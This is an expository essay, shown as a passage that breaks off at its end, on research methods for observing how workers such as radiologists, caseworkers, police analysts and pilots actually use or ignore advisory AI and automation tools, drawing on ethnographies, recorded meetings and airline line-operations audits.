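# Methods for observing how operators actually work around AI tools

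## What operators do around AI tools and why records miss it

Many workplaces use AI tools that give advice and leave the decision to an operator, a person who uses the tool as part of their job. A tool might mark a scan for a radiologist, give a call screener a risk score, or suggest to a clerk how to categorise a claim. Operators do not always use a tool the way designers and managers assume or safety documents describe. Some ignore its output without saying so, some check it in undocumented ways, and some adjust their inputs to get the result they want. Organisations' records contain little about this, so researchers have had to find other ways to observe it.

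In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare caseworkers decide whether a report of suspected abuse or neglect needs an investigation. A tool called the Douglas County Decision Aide gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will enter out-of-home care within two years. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of the teams' meetings in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* In one meeting, the caseworkers discussed a complex report but could not agree whether the evidence justified an investigation. They then opened the score, which was an 8. One of them remarked, "It's like, eh?", and the score did not help them decide.

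Suppose the team then closed the report. An 8 is in the lower half of the scale, so the decision is consistent with the score, and the software may well log that someone opened the score. Anyone who reads the file later will count this as a case where the team consulted the tool and agreed with it, although the score played no part in the decision.

The episode was not unusual. County procedure told caseworkers to make an initial assessment before opening the score, then consider the score in their final decision. When the score agreed with them, they said so and went on to the next report. They disregarded mid-range scores and mostly explained away scores that contradicted them, once closing a report that had scored 19. The transcripts cover 207 reports, a subset of which the county had randomly assigned to teams with access to the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in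 which a score changed the decision.

### Imagined, done and disclosed work

Safety researchers describe this kind of gap as the difference between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, defines work-as-imagined as the explicit or implicit assumptions people hold about how work should be done, and work-as-done as how people actually do it, in a specific case or routinely. He traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. In Douglas County, the team was supposed to weigh the score before deciding, but it had usually made up its mind already.

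Hollnagel attributes the gap mostly to distance. People who plan their own day notice quickly when the plan fails and revise it. People who write procedures for others do so at another time and place, with late and incomplete information, and rarely learn how the work turned out. He adds that the gap may or may not be a problem, but that safety management must match work-as-done. In *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams likewise value the two concepts because they let people compare the two versions of work without deciding which is right.

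*Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) describes a third term, work-as-disclosed, as what people say or write about work. It tends to differ from work-as-done because the speaker lacks knowledge, technical details are hard to convey, or disclosure might have consequences. The surgeon Craig McIlhenny gives an example in HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a collection of short accounts from healthcare staff. Operating theatres that use lasers need a written safety policy, which a supervisor from a distant site typically writes when the hospital buys the laser. Where the policy does not suit local use, the team develops workarounds. When the supervisor visits, the staff say that everyone follows the rules exactly.

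These accounts are anecdotes and do not show how common the pattern is, but they do show why asking operators is not enough. *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes* (Shorrock, 2024) uses the term "taboo" for work that people do but do not disclose. It also lists work-as-observed and work-as-measured among the proxies for work-as-done, so an observer's notes and a software log are proxies too, each with its own omissions.

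### Reliance and override

Most studies try to measure reliance, the degree to which an AI output changes or determines what the operator does. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. They also warn against inferring reliance from agreement, because a person may agree with the tool without having been influenced by its advice.

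An operator can agree with a tool most of the time without relying on it. Suppose each flags one case in ten, and the operator never looks at the tool. If their flags are unrelated, both will pass 81 cases in 100 and both will flag one, so they will agree 82% of the time. In practice they respond to some of the same evidence and will usually agree more often than that, so even a 90% agreement rate is possible with no reliance.

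To measure an AI tool's influence, a researcher needs to know what the operator would have decided without its output. Laboratory studies can arrange this by having people answer, see the advice and answer again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential protocol like this, but 20 also relied on novices, so they are less informative about experienced staff. Workplaces seldom record a first answer. The Douglas County transcripts are valuable mainly because they captured one, spoken aloud before anyone opened the score. Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether scores and decisions were associated and found no significant relationship, but this is weaker evidence than the conversations because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect across the full scale.

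Another method is to make the tool available for a random subset of cases and compare outcomes with the rest. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports such an evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Access to a risk score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. So operators in the same line of work, with a broadly similar tool, did rely on it. Timing may explain the difference, since supervisors in Northampton County received the score with the case records rather than after a discussion, but the two sites differ in too many ways to be sure. The comparison also measures only an average effect, so it cannot identify the individual decisions that the score influenced.

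Reliance is even harder to measure with tools that generate text. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, notes that workers may accept, edit, ignore or avoid a tool's advice. It also found that using the tool changed conversations with customers even after the stage where the AI assisted, an effect that a count of accepted suggestions would miss.

An override is a recorded decision to depart from an AI output. Managers like override rates because they are easy to collect, but the rate depends on how accepting the organisation is of overrides. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), a study of a scoring tool in homeless services, county workers said there were official ways to contest a score that did not fit a client, but that the organisation discouraged workers from using them. A low override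 rate in such an organisation may reflect this discouragement more than the quality of the scores.

### Three behaviours and their traces

Silent non-use means that an operator ignores an AI output when making a decision and does not record having ignored it. The operator may still have opened the output. An insurance clerk, for example, may click on a fraud score because the form will not close otherwise, and then decide from the documents alone. Operators who do this are not necessarily hostile to the tool. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance, and the caseworkers followed the protocol closely.

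An informal check is a verification of an AI output that no procedure requires and no system records. A clerk whose software reads the total off an invoice may add up the lines on a calculator. A radiologist may ask a colleague at the next desk to glance at a flagged spot. Some of the Douglas County teams guessed the score before they opened it, which comes close to an informal check because they could then compare their guess with the score.

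Input gaming means choosing, omitting or altering what goes into a tool to get a desired output. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), a two-year ethnography of a midwestern US agency, describes it best. Caseworkers there rate each foster child on a 104-item assessment. An algorithm turns the ratings into recommended mental health services, a level of foster care from 1 to 5, and monthly pay for the foster parents. Caseworkers raised the ratings to secure higher pay and keep a good placement from collapsing, sometimes under pressure from foster parents who expected their usual rate. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no openings, they altered the ratings to fit a place that did. One consultant described editing scores before the holiday season for a child who fell into a manic depression at that time every year, because the assessment covered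 only the past 30 days.

The behaviours leave different traces, and the table sets out where an investigator might look for them.

| Behaviour | On screen | In the tool's log | In the room | In the operator's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent non-use | An open output that the operator skims or skips | An "opened" event and a decision that may match by coincidence | A shrug, a remark or nothing | Faint, since nothing notable happened |
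| Informal check | A second window or an old file | At most a longer pause before the decision | A calculator, a phone call, a question to a colleague | Good for a striking catch, poor for routine checks |
| Input gaming | Values that change before submission | Ordinary-looking entries, plus repeat submissions if the software keeps them | Advice from an experienced colleague | Clear, but risky to disclose |

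Logs are least useful for detecting behaviour that looks like normal work. Saxena and Guha report that new caseworkers learned from seasoned ones how to obtain higher payments "without raising any red flags", so the entries had to look plausible. The agency's caseworkers also usually scored the assessment on paper with the foster parents and typed it in later. If a rating changed in between, the software would hold only the typed version.

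People can also leave things out unintentionally, because they don't remember or never noticed them. According to one account in HindSight, clinicians almost always ventilate patients too hard during resuscitation without noticing, even though they know it is harmful. The wording of a question can also matter. Saxena and Guha's participants all recognised the assessments they filled in but did not actively recognise the automated parts, so they might not have been able to answer a direct question about "the algorithm". *The importance of understanding work-as-done* (Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton, 2023) follows earlier work on research methods in distinguishing interviews, which give access to what people think and believe, from observation, which gives access to what they do.

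### Why a safety argument depends on them

A safety argument is an organisation's reasoning for why a system is safe enough to use. For AI tools, it often rests on human review, with the tool and the person each catching some of the other's mistakes. Each of the three behaviours affects how strong that argument is in a different way.

Silent non-use, in which an operator opens a tool's output but doesn't use it in the decision, removes a supposed safeguard. For example, an operator working alone might miss 10 of every 100 dangerous cases, and a tool might miss 20. If their misses are unrelated and the operator acts on every correct warning, together they miss only 2. If the operator ignores the output in half the decisions, they miss 6. The safety document will still list 2 misses per 100, and the log will appear to support that figure because it shows that the operator opened the outputs.

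An operator's informal check acts as a safeguard, but nobody maintains it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a fault made a child welfare tool show call workers miscalculated risk scores. Their decisions followed the correct score more closely than the one on the screen, so in some cases they had corrected for the error. The decision data show that workers did this but not how. If they relied on a habit, like looking up a family's history in another system, then a new interface, a heavier workload or a change of staff could end it. The organisation would then see more errors, even though neither the tool nor the written procedure had changed.

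Input gaming corrupts the evidence of the tool's accuracy. At the agency that Saxena and Guha studied, the ratings no longer reflected the children's true mental health needs. An evaluator who used them to test whether the algorithm places children at the right level of care would be relying on figures that caseworkers had chosen to get the placement. Gaming can also distort later decisions. The agency repeated the assessment every six months, and a therapist there complained that people based decisions on changes in the scores. A child whose first ratings were inflated could seem to recover when a later caseworker entered honest ones.

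### What to ask of a method

Three questions apply to any method for observing operators: what it can see, how far it changes what it sees, and what it costs.

A method's detection probability is the chance that it records a behaviour when the behaviour occurs. If the method raises no false alarms, the rate it reports is the true rate multiplied by this probability. A reported rate of 6% could mean that operators game 6% of inputs and the method catches every instance, or that they game 60% and it catches one in ten. Without an estimate of the detection probability, readers can't tell which is true, and a reported rate of zero doesn't show that gaming is rare. The probability also varies by behaviour, so a tool's log may capture every repeated submission but no phone calls.

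The second question is about reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by being observed or measured. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), for example, workers relied less on AI once an evaluator could see them using it.

It is easy to underestimate how much work observation takes. For Saxena and Guha's study, the first author sat in on 80 meetings, more than 90 hours of scheduled time, before the 20 interviews began. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues had 52 meetings on video but could use only 41, because the other recordings did not save properly. Assistants then transcribed and coded the usable recordings by hand. Under the agreement with the county, the team cannot share the transcripts and must destroy them when the agreement ends, so other researchers will not be able to code them for behaviours that the first team was not looking for.

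## Shadowing and workplace ethnography

Shadowing means following an operator through ordinary work and writing down what happens, including what the operator does with the AI tool's output. Workplace ethnography continues this for months or years and adds interviews, documents and meetings. In both methods, the researcher is present and can notice what the software does not record.

### How a study runs

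Researchers need the organisation's permission, which may not cover the work they most want to see. Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, describes three years of fieldwork with Dutch police who used an algorithm to predict crime. She wanted to ride along with patrol officers, but negotiating that access took years. She therefore started at a desk in a station's intelligence department, where she stayed for about two years, and in that time arranged about a year with the emergency response officers. Some organisations she approached for smaller studies turned her away, apparently afraid of what she might disclose. Published ethnographies come from workplaces that agreed to be observed, which may differ from those that refused.

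The individual operators have to agree as well. For *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch shadowed staff in two Danish radiology departments. They explained the study to each participant, collected signed consent and told people they could withdraw it. The paper identifies participants by Greek letters and omits their gender and age. These precautions matter because field notes may show that an employee ignores a tool the employer has paid for.

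The researcher must next decide whom to follow and when. In the early months of a study in an American hospital, Lebovitz spent three or four days a week in departments that used AI tools, but only about a third of the diagnoses she observed involved one (*Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). At that rate, a researcher who wants 300 AI-assisted decisions has to observe about 900. A researcher who comes only in the daytime will also miss what happens on night shifts. A Dutch patrol officer told Waardenburg that officers stayed very quiet on the radio when the control centre wanted someone to attend a bicycle theft at the end of a night shift, because the case would mean hours of typing.

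Lebovitz wrote in a notebook while the radiologists worked and expanded her notes after leaving the hospital each day. For each case involving an AI tool, she recorded how the radiologist used it, how much they considered its output, and any reaction, spoken or not.

Observers can also ask questions while the case is still on the screen, a technique called contextual inquiry. In one of the Danish departments, an AI tool had replaced the first of two radiologists who read each low-risk breast scan. A radiologist told Galsgaard and Buch that seeing the tool listed as first reader changed how they read the scan. The researchers asked whether this was just part of the procedure. The radiologist explained that the two readings should be independent, but the tool's name showed that it had rated the scan low-risk. The radiologist now zoomed in on the tool's marks to look for errors "instead of reading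 the images objectively". The radiologist might not have mentioned such a small habit in an interview weeks later.

In thinking aloud, operators voice their thoughts as they work. Researchers usually have to ask for this, and it can feel unnatural. In the American hospital, the radiologists did it unprompted because they were explaining their reasoning to the students and residents they were training. These explanations may still be tidier than the radiologists' actual thinking, so they are partly work-as-disclosed.

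Afterwards the researcher codes the notes, which means attaching short labels to passages and looking for patterns among the labels. Galsgaard and Buch did this twice, first looking for passages that supported or contradicted their hypotheses from earlier literature, then rereading everything for what the hypotheses didn't cover.

Finally, the researcher can take the interpretation back to the people observed, a step often called member checking. Waardenburg did something similar at the end of her fieldwork, when she asked the two longest-serving intelligence officers to reconstruct how their work had changed since the algorithm arrived. However, people may agree out of politeness or reject an unflattering account that is true. If the finding is about something operators hide from their managers, the researcher also cannot show it to the managers without breaking a confidence.

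### Radiologists who all opened the result

The American fieldwork grew into a much larger study. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, draw on ten months and more than 500 hours of observation at a teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They documented over 1,000 diagnoses by 40 radiologists and conducted 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks.

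The study compares three departments. One searched CT scans for signs of lung cancer, one read mammograms for breast cancer, and one estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. Each had an AI tool that used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for its output. In all three, radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the tool's, which differed from theirs in most cases.

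Every radiologist displayed the tool's result, so a log of these events would probably have shown full adoption in all three departments. Lebovitz and colleagues saw differences in what the radiologists did next, and labelled some passages in their notes "pausing to consider AI results" or "updating original diagnosis", and others "quickly disregarding AI results". Only the lung radiologists regularly did the first two.

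When the tool marked a spot that a lung radiologist had not, the radiologist zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked up older scans. One radiologist examined three such marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. This is good evidence of reliance, because the observer knew what the radiologist had concluded before he opened the tool's result.

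When the tool failed to load for another lung radiologist, she messaged the technician, phoned when she got no answer, and put the case aside while she waited. After learning that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool. She would be unlikely to go to this trouble if she never used the output.

In the breast department, radiologists made the same click, looked briefly at the tool's marks and dismissed them. They evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. "I blow so many things off," one of them said about the marks. They mostly dismissed marks on tissue they had already judged normal, and they were not reassured when the tool failed to mark something that worried them. A few saw some value in the tool for very dense tissue, but they did not regularly use it in their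 final judgement.

The bone-age tool automatically entered its estimate in the draft report. In one case a radiologist put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She wondered aloud why, looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, and kept her answer. Software that stored both the draft and the final report could have revealed such a disagreement, but not that she had tried and failed to make sense of the tool's estimate.

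The breast and bone-age departments therefore show silent non-use on a large scale. The lung radiologists' extra work resembles an informal check, since the rule about the tool covered when to look at its result, not how to test it. Lebovitz and colleagues found no significant differences in attitudes to AI between the departments, so an attitude survey would probably have missed the difference in how they used the tools.

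Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that may explain why the departments differed: whether the tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could use to test its output. Lung radiologists had detailed CT scans to search, breast radiologists had the least time, and bone-age assessment relied on a single X-ray. Because the study covered only three departments, which differed in all these ways at once, it cannot show how much each factor mattered.

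Shadowing can show whether operators rely on a tool, but researchers need other data to judge whether they should. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of a spot that the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged the spot benign. Relying on the tool might have spared the patient a second visit, but nobody can be sure without long-term health records.

### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

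When operators make decisions by talking to each other, researchers can record them on video instead of observing in person. Eiermann and colleagues did this with the child welfare teams in Douglas County. Of the 52 recordings, 41 were usable, and they contain roughly 42 hours of discussion about 207 reports, or about 12 minutes per report. Transcripts let researchers return to the exact words, and the team did its qualitative analysis twice, independently, using written memos to resolve disagreements. However, it could identify speakers only within a meeting, by clues like clothing, so it could not tell whether the same few people dismissed the AI tool's scores each time.

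The researchers used a logistic regression, which models how the odds of a decision change with the score, and found no significant relationship between scores and decisions. The coefficient was −0.02 per point (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). The estimated odds of an investigation hardly changed from one score to the next, and chance could easily account for the small slope. However, the standard error is large enough that the odds could still differ several-fold between a score of 1 and a score of 20.

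A more precise estimate would not have shown whether operators relied on the scores, because a clear association would not have proved reliance, and no overall association could mean that the scores pushed some decisions up and others down. The transcripts add information about the order of events.

That order makes it possible to identify the two decisions that a high score changed. In one, the team had meant to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, and pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team had meant to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker no longer felt comfortable with the decision, and the team messaged the colleagues who had the open case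 to propose a single investigation. In both cases the score added no information about the allegation, but it led someone to reconsider an existing doubt.

The count of two changes in 207 reports underestimates how often scores mattered, because only some of the teams had access to them. It also leaves out weaker influence. One team decided to close a report but worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score", so they were considering the score even though they disagreed with it.

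The transcripts also contain the teams' reasons for dismissing scores. Caseworkers argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past, overreacted to particular factors such as alcohol, and lacked context. In four cases they justified closing a report by noting that the family already saw a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a counsellor. These reasons came after the teams had made up their minds, so they may be justifications more than causes. Some also involved a mistaken idea of the tool. For example, caseworkers expected high scores for parents with criminal records, although the model did not use these records. Interviews about the tool might have revealed the same error, but the transcripts show caseworkers making it as they worked.

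### Police predictions in the Netherlands

In Douglas County, the people who opened the score also made the decision, but Dutch police managers received an algorithm's predictions through intermediaries. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), a 31-month ethnography, found that these intermediaries eventually replaced the predictions with their own judgement. Waardenburg's dissertation reports 565 hours of observation in the intelligence department, 33 formal interviews and 47 management meetings.

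The software, called the Crime Anticipation System, displayed a map with coloured squares marking where burglaries and other crimes were likely at a given time. Managers hardly looked at the map. About 15 intelligence officers turned it into advice on where to send police. At first they copied out every prediction, which meant choosing a time slot from a menu 168 times for each weekly overview. The managers found the lists too long and did not know what the predictions were based on.

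The intelligence officers then tried to find out why a square turned red. The data scientists gave them the list of variables but could not say which ones had produced a particular prediction. So the officers looked for explanations in police records and began to edit the predictions. They cut the predicted time slots from an average of 28 to five and the locations from an average of 56 to two. For instance, they removed burglary predictions if no burglaries had happened the week before.

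In the last phase they largely stopped using the system. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel tool that sorted and summarised past police reports, and based their advice on that. The tool made no predictions, but they could follow how it arrived at a pattern. "We don't refer to CAS [the system] anymore," one officer said. Some still compared their conclusions with the map, but only after reaching them.

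The managers did not know about these choices. The head of the intelligence department told his staff to keep them from police management, who "just need a clear recommendation". The officers presented one slide with brief advice and no source. In an email from this period, the managers still gave burglary predictions as the reason for sending a specialist team to an area. Earlier, when burglaries had fallen by 47% in a year, the managers had credited the algorithm with much of the drop, although the officers were already discarding most of its output. The data scientists believed that the intelligence officers were making the predictions meaningful to the police.

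Waardenburg learned that the police did not rely on the algorithm because she sat at the next desk, did some of the officers' tasks herself and attended the department's meetings. An evaluator who had only the documents would have concluded that they did rely on it. Interviews with the managers would have supported this conclusion, since the managers believed it.

During her year with the emergency response officers, she also found that they disliked writing reports, which went into the kind of data that police algorithms learn from. In an average nine-hour shift they spent two and a half hours responding to incidents and three hours reporting on them. To avoid more typing, some set their radios to "unavailable" while they were driving around with nothing to do. Two officers said they had not arrested a boy for disturbing public order because the report would be too much hassle.

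The officers wanted less paperwork and were not trying to obtain a particular prediction, so this is not quite input gaming. It can still distort an algorithm, because unreported incidents are missing from its data. The radio system would have recorded "unavailable" as a fact, but Waardenburg knew it was false because she was sitting in the car.

### Informal checks in two Danish hospitals

Galsgaard and Buch spent far less time observing, in 20 sessions of two to three hours each, and held 24 interviews with 14 staff. They worked in 2022 and 2023, when Danish radiology had fully introduced only two AI tools for diagnosis.

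One of the tools graded knee arthritis. A radiographer took the X-ray, the tool returned a grade within 25 seconds, and the radiographer told the patient the result. On the first day, a more experienced supervising radiographer disagreed with the tool's grade, and a senior radiologist confirmed that it was wrong. The team in charge considered having someone check every result but decided against it because the tool was meant to save staff time. The team agreed to keep the error quiet and continue as planned.

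The radiographer who had been on duty that day began taking "an extra look" at the X-rays and comparing them with the tool's written explanation. When the two clearly conflicted, the radiographer asked a senior colleague. This was not part of the job, and a manager maintained that radiographers did not assess the images. The hospital had rejected a formal check, but this informal one took time, so the tool saved less work than the plan assumed.

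In the breast-screening department at the other hospital, two radiologists had habits that a departmental average would have hidden. One often ignored the tool because it seemed only to slow the work down. The other began rechecking the tool's marks and spending much longer on each image after two colleagues overlooked a tumour in an area it had flagged. The patient came back for examination only because those colleagues had noticed something else in the same breast.

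### Limits and replies

These studies cover few workplaces: one American hospital, one county, two Danish departments and, for most of the Dutch fieldwork, one police station. They therefore don't show how common silent non-use is among radiologists or police in general. Researchers can partly compensate by comparing groups at the same site. Urbanside's three departments were in the same hospital, so a hospital-wide policy or culture cannot explain why only one of them used its tool. Waardenburg also attended 14 regional and national meetings of intelligence officers, where, by the end of her fieldwork, officers from other stations were also saying that they needed to substitute the predictions. This suggests that the practice was not limited to one station, although she only heard it described at those meetings.

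The results also depend on what the observer can recognise. A radiologist who changes the contrast of a scan may be reading the image in the usual way or testing a mark made by the tool. To tell these apart, Lebovitz and colleagues attended radiology conferences and vendor events before the fieldwork and observed many cases without AI. Waardenburg began her research knowing nothing about AI, and for a time she answered technical questions by saying that she was not a computer scientist. Eventually she phoned one of the police data scientists and asked for a full explanation. An observer who mistook the Excel tool for part of the prediction system would have missed the study's main finding. Recordings are safer than notes in this respect, because notes contain only what the observer thought worth writing down, so a colleague who helps to code them cannot correct this kind of mistake.

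Observers and cameras cannot record unspoken thoughts. In Douglas County, the screen showed each score beside the percentage of children with that score who were likely to enter out-of-home care, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers may have ignored the percentages, or that the percentages in the middle of the scale were too similar to be useful. The transcripts do not show which explanation is right. Radiologists who work alone are even harder to study, because one who glances at a mark and moves on may have ignored it or considered it briefly. An observer can immediately compare a score with a decision, but tools that write text would make the comparison harder, because an operator may take an idea from a draft without copying a word of it.

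Observers can gauge what a tool contributes by watching the same people work without it. Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists during technical failures and while they read scans for other sites that had different systems. If operators work the same way without the tool, it probably contributes little. If they wait for it or search longer, as one lung radiologist did, it contributes something even if they never say so. In Douglas County, the software did not calculate scores for reports that arrived after 5 pm, so the teams guessed what the score would have been and had to decide without it. These comparisons are only suggestive, since failures and late reports do not occur at random. The county's randomised trial offers a fairer comparison.

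To see behaviour that operators conceal, an observer needs to stay long enough to be trusted. Operators mostly hide things from people who can punish them, and after some months an observer may no longer seem like someone who can. The patrol officers nicknamed Waardenburg "the professor" and gave her tasks like guarding roadblocks. The intelligence officers discussed in front of her what they kept from their managers. But this closeness also made her part of the work. She helped new intelligence officers settle in by explaining how to use the prediction system, so she had some influence on the behaviour she was studying. The fieldwork was also hard on her personally, because she saw a great deal of violence and death on patrol and had to relive it when she analysed her notes.

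Shadowing and recording caught silent non-use in all of these workplaces except the Danish knee X-ray department, and they caught informal checks in several. They caught no clear case of input gaming. This may be because the operators had little opportunity for it: a scanner produces the image that a radiology tool reads, and the Douglas County model used old administrative records that the teams could not edit during a meeting. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of whether shadowing would detect gaming elsewhere. Saxena and Guha's ethnography did find gaming, at an agency where caseworkers entered the ratings themselves. Even there, to see a rating change, an observer would have to be present both when the caseworker and the foster parents agreed on it on paper and when the caseworker typed it in.

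## Observation audits modelled on airline line operations

An ethnographer can learn a great deal about one workplace, but cannot easily measure how often a behaviour occurs across a large organisation. Airlines can measure this with the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). Trained observers, most of them pilots at the same airline, sit in the cockpit's spare seat (the jump seat) on a sample of ordinary flights. They all use the same form to record the problems each crew meets and how the crew deals with them, so the airline can count the results.

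Much of what these observers see is pilots working with automation. An autopilot or a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, mostly follows fixed rules, unlike the AI tools that radiologists or caseworkers use. But pilots, like the users of those tools, have to decide what to enter, whether to check the result and when to take over.

### From teamwork to threats and errors

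*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by Klinect, Murray and colleagues, traces the method they developed to 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used the lessons of a new teamwork course during real flights. Delta's data from simulator training and from line checks, in which an examiner flies with a crew to assess it, showed whether pilots were proficient but not how they normally worked together. Delta and the University of Texas therefore sent observers on more than 450 scheduled flights within three months. The observers described each phase of the flight and rated the crew on skills such as leadership and managing workload. A letter assured pilots that the observations were not line checks and that all data would go straight to the university.

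Other airlines copied the audit, and the researchers then widened it from teamwork to threats and errors. They assumed that both occur on ordinary flights and that how the crew manages them matters most. Klinect and colleagues date the first audit of this kind to 1996, at Continental Airlines, while the *History* from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives 1997.

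The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a guide for airlines, defines the main terms of this framework, which is called threat and error management:

- A **threat** is an event or error that the crew did not cause, that makes the flight more complex, and that the crew must manage to keep it safe. Examples are a thunderstorm or a mistake by an air traffic controller.
- An **error** is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what the crew or the airline intended or expected.
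- An **undesired aircraft state** is a position, condition or attitude of the aircraft that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces safety margins.

For example, a controller might assign a different runway shortly before departure, which is a threat. If the pilots hurry, enter the new route incorrectly and skip the check that would have revealed the mistake, they have made two errors. If the aircraft then turns the wrong way after take-off, it is in an undesired state. The observer records whether the pilots correct the turn.

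### How an audit runs

The FAA lists ten operating characteristics and advises airlines to keep all of them. Klinect and colleagues do not count a project as a LOSA if any is missing. One is that observers join only regular scheduled flights, never training flights or line checks. Five are meant to earn the pilots' trust: management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together, crews can refuse to take part, the data are confidential and never used for discipline, the airline chooses and trains observers carefully, and pilots hear the results. The other four protect the quality and usefulness of the data: a targeted observation form, a trusted place to store the data, a review before analysis, and a final list of targets for improvement.

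An airline should get its pilots' association to endorse the audit before it starts. At least a month before the first observed flight, management and the association send every pilot a letter that explains the purpose and promises confidentiality. The FAA warns that pilots who think management is spying on them will give an "angel" performance. It also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident, because pilots are unusually sensitive to observation during that time.

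A steering committee then decides which flights to sample. For a full audit, the FAA suggests dividing the observations among aircraft fleets in proportion to their departures, with at least 50 for each fleet. At some airlines, management and the association each list acceptable observers, then choose people who are on both lists. Typically 10 to 20% of the team comes from outside the airline, because outsiders notice problems that staff have stopped seeing.

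Observers spend two or three days in a classroom, where they learn to use the form and practise on scripted scenarios. Each then makes trial observations on one or two flights and discusses them with a trainer. If an observer's account lacks details that they cannot recall, the airline discards it and asks for another observation.

On the day of the flight, the observer asks the crew's permission and steps away while they discuss it. If they refuse, the observer takes another flight without asking why. In the cockpit, the observer writes only brief notes in a pocket notebook, since filling in a form would distract the crew. The observer interrupts only if they think the flight is in serious and immediate danger. Crews often ask for feedback after landing, and the observer must politely decline.

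The observer fills in the form afterwards, using codes for threats, errors and undesired states so that flights can be compared. For each error, the observer records who noticed it, how the crew responded and what happened next. The observer also writes a narrative of the flight, which other people can use to check the codes. Klinect and colleagues note that writing up one flight can easily take three to four hours. At that rate, the write-ups for an audit of 300 flights would take 900 to 1,200 hours.

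A data analyst compares each form with its narrative and corrects the codes. Next, a small group from the airline's departments and the pilots' association checks the recorded errors against the manuals. For example, if an observer recorded that a pilot failed to call out an altitude, but the airline has no written procedure for that callout, the group deletes the error.

The final report is typically 60 pages long and gives the airline targets such as fewer unstable approaches, meaning descents to the runway at the wrong speed, height or angle. The whole process takes 6 to 12 months, and the FAA recommends repeating it every three years to check for improvement.

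Continental repeated its audit in 2000 and found 70% fewer approaches that failed to meet the airline's criteria for stability than in 1996, as well as better use of checklists. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the airline's new training worked. The figure comes from Continental's own manager of human factors training, and Klinect and colleagues quote it without the underlying rates, so the fall could have been from 30% of flights to 9% or from 3% to 0.9%. There was also no comparison airline, so other changes during those four years may have contributed.

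Smaller improvements are even harder to interpret. In a hypothetical FAA example, unstable approaches fall from 16% of flights to 12%, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. If each audit had covered 300 flights, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

### What audits found about automation

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) shows what these audits can reveal about automation. The working group, which included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, compared combined audit data from 9,155 flights worldwide and more than 2,200 of the observers' narratives with accident reports, incident reports and interviews.

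Observers had rated how well each crew managed its automation. In the sample that supplied the narratives, they rated this poor or marginal on about 3% of flights before departure, 10% during take-off and climb, and 12% during descent, approach and landing. The percentages were almost the same in a separate sample of 1,757 flights.

The observers also coded individual automation errors, such as a wrong altitude setting. Of these errors, 47% occurred during descent, approach and landing. Most had no consequences, but 37% were associated with a further error or an undesired aircraft state. Crews noticed and dealt with 52% before that could happen. Accident reports alone could not have provided these figures, because they leave out flights where the crew caught its mistake or was lucky.

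Airlines require pilots to verify what they or their colleagues enter into the flight management computer, and the group's findings on these checks are among the most relevant to AI tools. The group found errors in this verification in almost 60% of the accidents it reviewed, more than twice the share in the observed flights. Even so, incomplete checks were common on ordinary flights and rarely affected the aircraft's path.

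According to the group, pilots may depart from a procedure because it doesn't fit the situation, because it is too detailed or prescriptive, or because they are too busy to complete it. Often nothing bad happens when they skip it. The databases in flight computers are usually right, so a thorough check seldom finds anything, and a busy pilot can easily find a better use for the time. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and tried to train its pilots to be more suspicious.

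An accurate AI tool could have the same effect. If it makes a serious mistake in one case in 200, an operator who checks every output will find nothing wrong in the other 199. If managers respond to a missed mistake by requiring more checks, operators may skip those too. The working group likewise concluded that stricter procedures alone would not solve the problem.

Some crews followed the procedures, calling out and checking every change of autopilot mode correctly, and still misunderstood what the aircraft would do. Crews who avoided this confusion tended to think ahead, and their knowledge and briefings went beyond what the airline required. An audit that recorded only departures from procedure would have missed this behaviour.

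The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group relied on several sources because each has gaps:

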